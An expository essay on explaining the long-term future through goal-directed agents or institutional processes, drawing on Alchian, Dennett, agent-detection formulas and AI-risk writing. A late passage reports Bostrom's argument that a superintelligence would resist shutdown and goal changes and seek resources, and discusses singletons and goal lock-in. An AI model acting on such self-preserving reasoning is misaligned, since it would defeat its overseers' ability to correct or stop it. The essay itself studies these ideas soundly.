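# Goal-directed actors or institutional processes: how to describe the forces that shape the long-term future

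## What the two kinds of description say

People who write about the long-term future, meaning the next few centuries and beyond, give two kinds of explanation for what will shape it. Some start from actors and their goals. A government wants security, a company wants profit, an AI system pursues whatever objective its training left it with, and the future depends on which of them succeed. Others start from the conditions under which actors work, such as rules, rewards, and rivals who will take over if someone falls behind. On this view, nobody may have chosen the outcome, and replacing one actor with another would change little.

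An *agent description* explains or predicts outcomes in terms of actors' goals and beliefs. A *process description* explains or predicts them in terms of rules, incentives, competition or selection, regardless of who the actors are. Economists and sociologists have long argued about which to prefer. People who worry about AI have now taken up the argument because it affects whether to work on the goals of particular AI systems or on the competition among the companies and states that build them.

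### One price cut, described twice

Suppose ten bakeries in a town sell a loaf for $4. A new shop opens with a better oven and sells the same loaf for $3.50. A month later, one of the ten cuts its price to $3.50.

In the agent description, the owner wants to stay in business. She believes that her customers will walk to the new shop if she keeps charging $4, and that she can cover her costs at $3.50, so she cuts her price. Anyone who knew her goal and beliefs could have predicted the cut.

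The process description leaves out what she thinks and wants. Customers buy the cheaper bread. A bakery that stays at $4 sells too few loaves to pay the rent, and within a year it closes. After that year, every remaining bakery charges $3.50, whether its owner calculated that price, copied a neighbour or printed it by mistake.

The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the general argument that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever reasoning led to their results. To survive, firms only need to do better than their actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit. He compared them to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving tomorrow, even though the travellers didn't know. If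 the petrol were on another road, the traffic pattern would change even if every traveller took the same route as before. Individual motivation and foresight, Alchian concluded, "while sufficient, are not necessary". He did not deny that people in business have aims, but he left aims out at first to see what remained. He then added some back, noting that firms copy visible successes and that a bad copy is occasionally an improvement.

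One account of the bakery explains why this owner cut her price, and the other explains why bread costs $3.50 in this town. Alchian gives a clearer example of the difference. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average ratio of labour to capital falls among the remaining firms even though no firm has changed its own. Nobody could learn from the survey answers how the industry had changed.

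### The terms

An agent, in the broad sense from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out, is a being with the capacity to act. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy marks the edge of the idea with examples: ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which a fire does not. A goal is an outcome that an agent tends to bring about, changing what it does when something gets in the way. A belief is what the agent takes to be the case, rightly or wrongly. Beliefs settle which action a goal leads to: had the baker thought her customers loyal, the same wish to stay open would have kept her price at $4. (Whether a firm or a program really has goals, or whether it merely pays to predict it as if it had them, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, is a separate matter.)

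A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, and theorists model the agent as trying to make that number as high as possible. Say that staying open at $3.50 scores 10 for the baker, staying open at $4 scores 15, and closing scores 0. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of survival at $3.50 and a 40% chance at $4, her expected scores are 9 and 6, so the model predicts that she will cut the price. Theorists don't suppose that she has these figures in her head; they use them because the results of her choices are uncertain. Alchian pointed out that nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit" when every option has a range of possible profits. A risky option with a high average profit is neither more nor less than a safe one with a lower average, so the agent needs some way to rank them, which a utility function provides.

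An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that organises what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* focuses on organisations such as governments, universities and business corporations, in which tasks define the roles and rules govern how people perform those tasks. Some economists also use the word for sets of rules alone, and in that wider sense a market is an institution. An incentive is a reward or penalty that a role or rule attaches to an action, such as a salesman's commission or a fine for filing late.

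Selection is the spread of some types of actor or practice because they survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. Incentives differ in an important way, because they affect only people who know and care about them. A commission has no effect on a salesman who doesn't, but the bakery that stays at $4 closes even if its owner never noticed the new shop. So a process description built on incentives still assumes agents in a minimal sense, people who want the money, though it doesn't have to specify who they are.

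In AI research, alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves intend. It is a term for describing agents, since it concerns a particular system and its users and doesn't specify what kind of market or arms race the system operates in.

The term "agent-based" can mislead, because the units in an agent-based simulation need not have goals. Such a simulation is a computer model of many interacting units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes that the units may stand for humans, institutions or microorganisms, and that formal rules fix what each of them does. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, a precursor of the method, households of two kinds move when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the neighbourhoods become far more segregated than any household required.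 Those households have a rudimentary goal. Alchian's travellers have none that affects their choice of road, so a simulation of them, which would be easy to program, would be agent-based and yet entirely a process description. Conversely, the claim that states seek security attributes a goal to actors but involves no simulation. When the modeller Joshua Epstein writes, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", he is asking for interacting units that generate the pattern, and those units need not have goals.

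### How both descriptions can be true

*Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List 2022) defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories through which one might describe the world. Psychologists talk about beliefs and desires, and social scientists about institutions and norms. One way List makes this precise is to treat each level as a way of sorting possible states of the world into bins, so that someone working at that level cannot tell apart two states in the same bin. The ten older bakeries, each of which has either cut its price or not, can be in 1,024 different combinations. A person who records only how many have cut has eleven bins, and "eight out of ten" covers 45 of the combinations. Which eight have cut may not matter for forecasting the price of bread, but it is what matters to the owner of the ninth bakery.

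Levels in this sense need not form a single ranking. List's example is that biology and geology may each be at a higher level than physics, while neither is higher than the other. Goals and market shares look like another such pair. Bakers in two towns could have the same aims but different market shares, or the same shares but different aims, so neither description is just a less detailed version of the other. A process description therefore need not be "deeper" than an agent description, nor an agent description more detailed.

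Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, use a bushfire to show when explanations compete. "Lightning started it" competes with "a discarded match started it", because it is very unlikely that both did. But lightning and climate change are compatible explanations, because one explains the fire at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. In the same way, "she cut the price to keep her customers" competes with "she misprinted the price list", but neither competes with "bakeries that stayed at $4 closed". Robertson and Wilson report that Angela Potochnik would reject the framework of levels, and that Markus Eronen would replace it with the simpler notions of scale and composition. Under those notions, either explanation of the baker's price would still be compatible with the one about closures.

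The two descriptions can be compatible without both being true. If the townspeople had been so attached to their old bakers that nobody switched, no bakery would have closed for keeping its price at $4, and the process description would be false, however good process descriptions are in general.

### Three standards

If both descriptions are true, we need other standards for comparing them. Three matter for the long-term future: how well a description predicts outcomes, whether it identifies what those outcomes depend on, and whether it shows where to intervene.

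Prediction sounds like the easy one, and a person might expect the truest account to win at it automatically. It need not. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the expected squared error of a statistical forecast into parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

$Y$ is the quantity to forecast and $\hat f$ is the model as estimated from data. The first term is noise that would remain even with a perfect model. The bias comes from getting the structure of the model wrong, and the last term comes from estimating the model from a limited sample. A model with the wrong structure can predict better than the correct one if it is much easier to estimate. For example, one forecaster might interview each baker and model her aims and beliefs, while another assumes that everyone will match the price of the cheapest loaf in town. The interviewer's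 model may be closer to the truth and still predict worse, because a few interviews are not enough to estimate the aims and beliefs of ten people accurately. With better evidence about the bakers, it could predict better. Shmueli also favours prediction as a test because we can see whether a forecast was accurate, whereas nobody can ever confirm an explanatory model.

A forecast can be accurate without explaining why something happens. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation should let us answer "what if things had been different" questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the account that grew from this. On that account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values, where an intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. This test excludes irrelevant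 factors. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but he wouldn't have got pregnant without them, so the pills explain nothing. By the same test, the bakery owner's goal helps explain her own price but not the price of bread in the town a year later. If she had cared more about making a point than about staying open, only the first of these would have been different.

The same account covers the range of conditions under which a dependence holds. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched (Hooke's law), until someone stretches it too far. "Bakeries that don't match the lowest price close" stays true through any number of changes of owner, but fails once an owner is rich enough to sell at a loss for years or the council fixes the price.

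The remaining standard is practical. Some philosophers treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, but many causes are beyond people's control. The price of bread depends on the weather in wheat country, which a town council can't change. If the council wants bread to stay at $4 so that bakers can pay their staff, talking one owner out of her price cut will probably just close her bakery, but a minimum price might work.

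The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies this to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He imagines companies that automate under competitive pressure until people no longer control the economy and eventually die out. One can blame the combined behaviour of many agents or the pressure to produce. Critch considers these accounts compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and the second suggests reducing the competition to a tolerable level. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. He also remarks that when a group is walking to a restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade everyone to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

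### Why the long run matters

Over a year or two, the choice of description often makes little difference. The baker's goals and the state of the market both predict a price of $3.50. Over centuries the two descriptions can lead to different predictions, because the baker dies. Institutions are typically trans-generational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and the Supreme Court of the United States would still be the Supreme Court with other judges on it. Influential occupants do change institutions, and the entry gives the example of Winston Churchill and the British government during the Second World War. The effects of selection also have time to accumulate. A practice that spreads 1% a year faster than its rival gains on it by a factor of about 145 in five hundred years, which is enough to outweigh most of what anyone intended at the start.

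That argument has two weak points. First, processes also end. Legislatures repeal rules, and a market can vanish along with its product. Second, some actors might find a way to make their goals permanent. A world government without rivals could perhaps do this, or an AI system that copied itself without changing its aims. If that happened, the actor's goals at the time would matter more than all the competition before it.

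The field is divided among four views. One is that the actors most able to steer the future will determine it, so we need to find out what they want. The opposing view is that competition, incentives and selection decide the outcome, and that the actors are largely interchangeable. Some philosophers hold instead that certain institutions are themselves agents with their own goals, which would make "actors or institutions?" a false choice. Others think that no level of description is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the question being studied.

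## When attributing goals is justified

An agent description works only for things that have goals, or that behave enough as if they did. People meet this condition, a falling stone doesn't, and firms, ministries and computer programs lie somewhere in between. According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so lets us predict its behaviour well and we have no easier way to get the same predictions.

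### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. Under the physical stance, the player traces the electrical signals through the machine from the keyboard to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. Under the design stance, the player reads the program and works out what it will make the machine do, which gives the right answer unless the machine breaks down. Under the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, looks for its best move, and expects that one. This method fails whenever the program plays worse than the player assumed, but it may be the only one available against a good program.

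The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. Dennett thought the choice between them was purely practical. Whether the computer "really" has beliefs makes no difference to the player's calculation.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the method. We treat something as a rational agent and ask what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been exposed to. Then we ask what it ought to want, starting, for people, with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. The predictions are often coarse. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but someone who knows him may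 be confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

Dennett argued in 1971 that we can expect attributing goals to a system to work when we have reason to think the system is well designed for its purposes, and when the design and physical stances are impractical. Travellers who landed on a planet full of unfamiliar creatures could attribute goals to them if they knew that natural selection had shaped them. The travellers could find out what the creatures need and predict that they will mostly do what secures it. A selection process can therefore be the reason an agent description succeeds. The same may hold for firms under competition, but only weakly, because the firms that survive in Alchian's account need not be the best possible ones.

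### The Martian

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a worry about this. Suppose Martians arrived who could predict everything people do from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat without imagining that it has beliefs. They would see clouds of particles instead of brokers and bids, yet they would know days ahead which ink marks would record the closing Dow Jones average. They would not need to attribute beliefs or desires to us. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on the observer's ignorance.

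Dennett replied that Martians who predicted every physical event would still miss a fact about the market if they didn't see that different events can amount to the same order. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, for example, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers as he dials. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers or worded the order differently, or if another broker had placed it.

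Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, learns that her caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human overhears this and predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the paths of everything on the road, including a vehicle that the car would have hit if it hadn't slowed down at a junction five miles away. The human didn't need to know about the junction, because a driver who wants to get home will deal with most of what happens on the way.

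In his remarks about the broker, Dennett wrote that society has "sockets", where many ways of doing something have much the same effect, just as different makes of spark plug fit the same engine. It also has "pivot points", where the outcome depends on what people believe or want. Someone who prefers to describe the long-term future in terms of processes rather than actors thinks, in effect, that most of the important positions in it are sockets.

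### Real patterns

Dennett needed a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones, because astrologers also find patterns in human affairs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew the same five black bars in every picture by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, then changed some of the dots at random. The bars are almost perfect in one picture and invisible in another.

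You can always send someone an exact copy of such a picture by listing each of the 900 dots as black or white, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Dennett proposed that a picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than this list, even if nobody has found that description. He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing much shorter will reproduce it.

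Suppose nine of the 900 dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, so you can send "bars ten dots wide, except for the following" and list the exceptions in 90 bits. Even with the rule added, the message is far shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions this way takes 2,250 bits, which is more than sending every dot. A more efficient code can describe the exceptions in about 730 bits, so the picture still contains a faint pattern. If half the dots are wrong, no code uses fewer than 900 bits on average.

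Goals can shorten a description in the same way. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate every future state of the grid exactly. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of these cells, and such a computer could play chess. Calculating its next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but an observer who knew the cells were playing chess could look for White's best move instead. She would sometimes be wrong, because the chess program has weaknesses or because stray cells drift in and damage the machine, but she would save enough work to justify a fair number of errors.

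### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A device description links inputs to outputs directly, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent description names a goal, such as "keep the room close to the setting", and assumes that the system mostly does what serves it. For a thermostat the two are about equally simple, so it is a good borderline case. For AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is much shorter than the list of numbers in its neural network.

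If the observer starts out with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over the possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability under the device descriptions, averaged over the possible devices. Because of the averaging, a family of descriptions that could have fitted anything gains little from fitting what actually happened.

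Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can move up, down, left or right, and each balloon is a possible goal. An agent may make mistakes, so the formula averages over every level of reliability from always choosing the best move to never choosing it. If each step has exactly one best move, and $k$ out of $T$ moves are best for a certain goal, the likelihood of the moves under that goal is

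$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-k} \cdot \frac{1}{T+1} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

The one-third is there because a mistaken move could have been any of the other three. A device, by contrast, reacts only to its context, meaning the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. If it meets a context $n$ times and always makes the same move, that context contributes a factor of $3!\,n!/(n+3)!$, and $M_d$ is the product of the factors for all contexts.

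Suppose the triangle makes ten moves that all lead to the red balloon, meeting five contexts twice each and making the same move both times. Under the red goal, $k$ is 10, so the likelihood is 1/11. That goal has a weight of one quarter, so $M_g$ is about 0.023. The other balloons add very little unless most of the moves suit them too. Each context contributes $3! \cdot 2!/5! = 0.1$, so $M_d$ is $0.1^5$, or 0.00001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.9996. If one of the ten moves had been a mistake, $M_g$ would drop to about 0.0008, and the probability would still be about 0.99.

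Now suppose the triangle paces in a corridor, alternating one step right and one step left, with all four balloons at the ends. For each balloon, five of the ten moves are best. Each goal therefore gives the moves a probability of $(1/3)^5 \times 1/11 \times 1/252$, so $M_g$ is about 0.0000015, hardly better than giving each of the four moves an equal chance every time. But the pacing involves only two contexts (an empty cell ahead after a step right, and an empty cell ahead after a step left), and each always leads to the same move. $M_d$ is therefore $(3! \cdot 5!/8!)^2$, or about 0.0003, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.005.

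Orseau and colleagues report results for longer paths:

| What the triangle did | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | almost 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 0.99999 |
| Followed the walls | almost 0 |
| Set off for one balloon, then switched to another | almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

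The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is clearer evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a system is unlikely to get there by simple reactions. The wall-follower is better described by the rule "When there is a wall in front, turn right" than by a desire to avoid walls. This is more surprising, since most people would be tempted to say that it has that desire. For the path with a change of mind, the high figure depends on letting an agent switch goals occasionally, without which the device description would have fit better.

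Neither description fit the random walk well, although the probability of 0.08 might suggest that the triangle was a device. Giving each move a one-in-four chance would have predicted the walk better than either of them. The formula only compares the two descriptions with each other, so one can come out ahead even if both are poor. The results also show only which description suits the triangle's behaviour, not how it works inside, because the experimenters chose its paths themselves.

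### Any behaviour maximises something

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because almost anything can count as an outcome in one. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without having goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes in the circumstances in which it makes it, and 0 to everything else it could have done. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), in reply to a common argument about advanced AI. That argument starts from theorems on which anyone who departs from maximising expected utility is following a strategy to which there is a better alternative, one that never does worse and does better in at least one situation. Some people concluded that a very capable AI system would maximise a utility function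 and would therefore pursue goals.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a similar result that covers beliefs as well as goals. An attribution consists of an environment the system supposedly believes it is in and an event it is supposedly trying to bring about at least once. Any system's behaviour is optimal under some attribution of this kind. If the behaviour is deterministic, some attribution makes it the only optimal behaviour. For example, we could say that a washing machine believes it will never achieve its goal unless it does exactly what it is about to do.

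McGregor and colleagues show that requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly with new information doesn't exclude such readings, at least for systems with no limits on memory or computation. If a system's behaviour is optimal under an attribution now, its later behaviour will be optimal under an updated version of the same attribution. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as if it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose an agent goes to room X if it succeeds at the first step and to room Y if it fails, and can't tell the rooms apart. Even if it succeeds nine times out of ten, it should then act as if it were in Y, because it has nothing left to gain in X.

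McGregor and colleagues see their result as a challenge to anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, wants to detect agents from behaviour alone. But Dennett had answered an early version of it in 1981. He suggested that the lectern in front of him might believe it stood at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. The lectern did stay there, but everyone already knew it would and had picked the beliefs and desires to match, so the attribution added no predictive power. In *Real Patterns* he made a related point about the dots. If we call the six pictures A to F, we can send any of them as a single letter, which looks much shorter than 900 bits. But a scheme with a name for every possible picture needs names that are 900 bits long.

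In the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, goals tailored to the behaviour do no better than random guessing. Replacing the four balloons with one goal for every possible sequence of ten moves, each of the form "do exactly this", gives $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, goals. One fits the triangle's moves perfectly, but its weight is less than a millionth, so $M_g$ is exactly $1/4^{10}$ whatever the triangle does, the same as for random guessing. For the ten moves to the red balloon, the probability that the triangle is an agent would fall from 0.9996 to about 0.09.

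Shah is right that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but knowing which one usually doesn't help predict the behaviour. Ronny Fernandez makes a similar point in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*. He accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but adds that if modelling a system as a utility maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will also look goal-directed. Grace (2021) goes further in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that the coherence theorems give some reason to expect advanced AI to have goals, though one has to measure how far existing systems behave that way.

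The reply to Shah works only if the observer has a short list of plausible goals before looking at the behaviour, and the mathematics doesn't supply one. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't rank attributions from better to worse. They suspect that taking limits on memory and computation into account would make such a ranking possible.

### The baker who wants to fail

Even when something is clearly an agent, its behaviour may not reveal its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns it into behaviour, well or badly. Any pair for which $p(R)$ equals the person's behaviour is a possible explanation.

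The bakery owner who cut her price to $3.50 may want to stay in business and be good at it. She may instead want to ruin the bakery but be so bad at it that she always does the opposite of what would ruin it. Or she may want nothing and cut prices by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit, so more observation can't settle which is right.

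Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the baker's behaviour can be turned into an explanation in which she wants nothing by adding a line or two that set the reward to zero everywhere and make the planner produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. A realistic account of her aims, habits and blind spots has to be longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little extra code, so the explanation that she wants to fail is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to succeed. Someone who used this method to find out how to help her might do the exact opposite of what she wants.

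This argument isn't conclusive, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition. But the problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose the triangle can only move left or right along a track. The formula from *Agents and Devices* then gives the red goal the same likelihood whether the triangle always approaches the red balloon or always retreats from it, because the formula averages over all levels of reliability, from always choosing the right move to never choosing it. With four possible moves, the tie disappears because three of them don't approach the balloon.

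Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody can derive them from observation alone. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Dennett's method includes some of these assumptions. Anyone who follows it starts by assuming that the baker is rational and wants what people ought to want, and so will never seriously consider that she wants ruin.

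Dennett accepted that some ambiguity would remain. He imagined two men, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her well overall and treat their own misses as noise, but their predictions sometimes differ, and neither can improve his method by studying where the other did better. Dennett thought that both patterns are real and that there is no further fact about which man has found her real beliefs. He had earlier called radically different interpretations that work equally well "practically negligible" for human beings.

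Whether he was right depends on what the explanation is for. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations all predict the same behaviour, so anyone who only wants to forecast what the baker will do as she is now can pick the most convenient one. The choice matters once she changes. With an excellent adviser, her shop will prosper if she wants it to succeed and close if she wants it to fail. Anyone forecasting the next few centuries has to allow for actors far more capable than any we have observed, and so can't ignore the difference.

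### Drawing the boundary

A further objection is that agency depends on how the observer sets up the problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four standard conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call the whole set of choices a reference frame.

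Abel and colleagues argue that the same system can be an agent in one frame and not in another. They illustrate the choice of a system's boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether something is the source of its own action depends on which causes we include. We also need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, because otherwise even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal. And a fixed rule that links each situation to an action is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

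Accepting that agency depends on a frame of reference doesn't require giving up the idea. Speed depends on one too, and physicists still measure it. Orseau and colleagues described their probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions. Dennett held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective matter. Abel and colleagues mention his idea as a possible rule for choosing frames, which is to use the one that predicts or explains best. If this rule works, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary, although they repeatedly call it that. Several frames may still do equally well.

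The boundary is the hardest of the four conditions for social systems to meet. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" that receives inputs and returns outputs one step at a time, and McGregor and colleagues also take the possible inputs and outputs as known. These assumptions are reasonable for a triangle on a grid or a program with recorded inputs and outputs. A court comes fairly close, since it receives filings and issues rulings, but a group needs more than clear inputs and outputs to be an agent in its own right.

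A market or a culture has no such list of moves. In the town with the bakeries, we could treat the average price of a loaf as the market's output and the cost of flour as its input. We could equally well treat closures and openings, or wages, as its outputs, and we could count the customers as part of the market or as part of its surroundings. Each choice produces a different sequence of moves, and so a different $M_g$ and $M_d$. Under one choice the market might look like an agent that wants cheap bread, and under another like a device that passes on costs. We can apply the formula to the baker, whose prices are her moves, but to apply it to the market we first have to decide where the market begins and ends and what counts as one of its moves.

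## The view that the future is decided by actors and their goals

Someone who holds this view can accept that markets have no clear boundary and that competition explains much of what firms and states do today. They claim that once an actor became powerful enough to stop worrying about rivals, the future would depend mainly on what that actor wanted.

### An actor without rivals

*What is a Singleton?* (Nick Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. Examples would be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were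 within reach.

A singleton could leave room for many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, or it could be a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. For example, states in an arms race may all prefer that nobody arms, yet each arms because the others do. A singleton could end the race. It could also change what selection favours, as a town council does when it sets a minimum price for bread. Bakeries would still compete, but not by selling below that price.

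Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. He also thought that surveillance and AI could make a singleton easier to establish, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those larger units grew by conquering their neighbours or uniting against them, and the last step, to a singleton, would leave no neighbours to unite against.

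Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. He would count a moral code whose followers favour one another until everyone else is better off joining, provided that it led to coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across the world. This example fits the view poorly because a code that spreads by rewarding those who adopt it is a clear case of selection, and only the result would need to be described as an agent.

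### From goals to outcomes

To forecast what a singleton would do, we need to know what it wants, which we can't infer from its intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Its orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being something the agent wants for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

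We may be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means help with so many goals that agents who want very different things will probably all pursue them. He discusses survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarises the position as humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. For example, a machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand would stop counting if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to resist both. Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek a lot of resources. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it has really made 32, unless it had something better to do with them.

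A simple calculation shows why goals would predict outcomes better than circumstances when an actor is more capable, though Bostrom doesn't make this comparison directly. Suppose there are ten independent routes to what an actor wants, and each has a 30% chance of being open. An actor who can find only one route succeeds 30% of the time, and a forecaster would have to inspect that route to know the result. An actor who can find all ten fails only if every route is closed, and the chance of that is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A forecaster who knows only what this actor wants can predict success and be right about 97% of the time. Dennett's example of the driver on his way home works for the same reason.

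The calculation assumes that nobody is working against the actor. If an equally capable actor wants the opposite, we can't tell from their goals who will win. Bostrom accepts that rivals of similar power complicate his argument in ways that nobody fully understands. He also says that we can expect a superintelligence without rivals to seek resources and use them for its final goal, but that it may do so in ways that would never occur to us.

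Instrumental convergence also lends some support to the process view. While several actors are still gathering resources and protecting themselves, they may behave alike whatever their final goals. During that period, an observer could describe events well as a process in which every actor expands or falls behind. The difference between an actor that wants to count grains of sand and one that loves humanity becomes obvious only once one of them can spend its resources as it likes.

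### Goals that outlast the people who set them

An actor could dominate the world for a decade and leave little trace a thousand years later. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called the claim about stability a weak point of his case because no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the case in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could build an institution that competently pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

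The institution would first have to preserve the goal. Writing does this poorly because we can't question the writer later, as when we want to know what the people who wrote the Bible would think of a new technology. A stored digital mind could answer such questions. The institution could protect it from random damage by keeping several copies and using the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

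The institution would also have to act on its goal. Existing institutions rely on people, who always want other things as well. Finnveden and colleagues propose replacing them with aligned AI systems. They think alignment would be easier here than usual, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive methods. But the systems would have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals, so the institution could reset them often. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. If that weren't enough, it could forbid the kinds of philosophy or technology that seemed likely to change its values. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part, because they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

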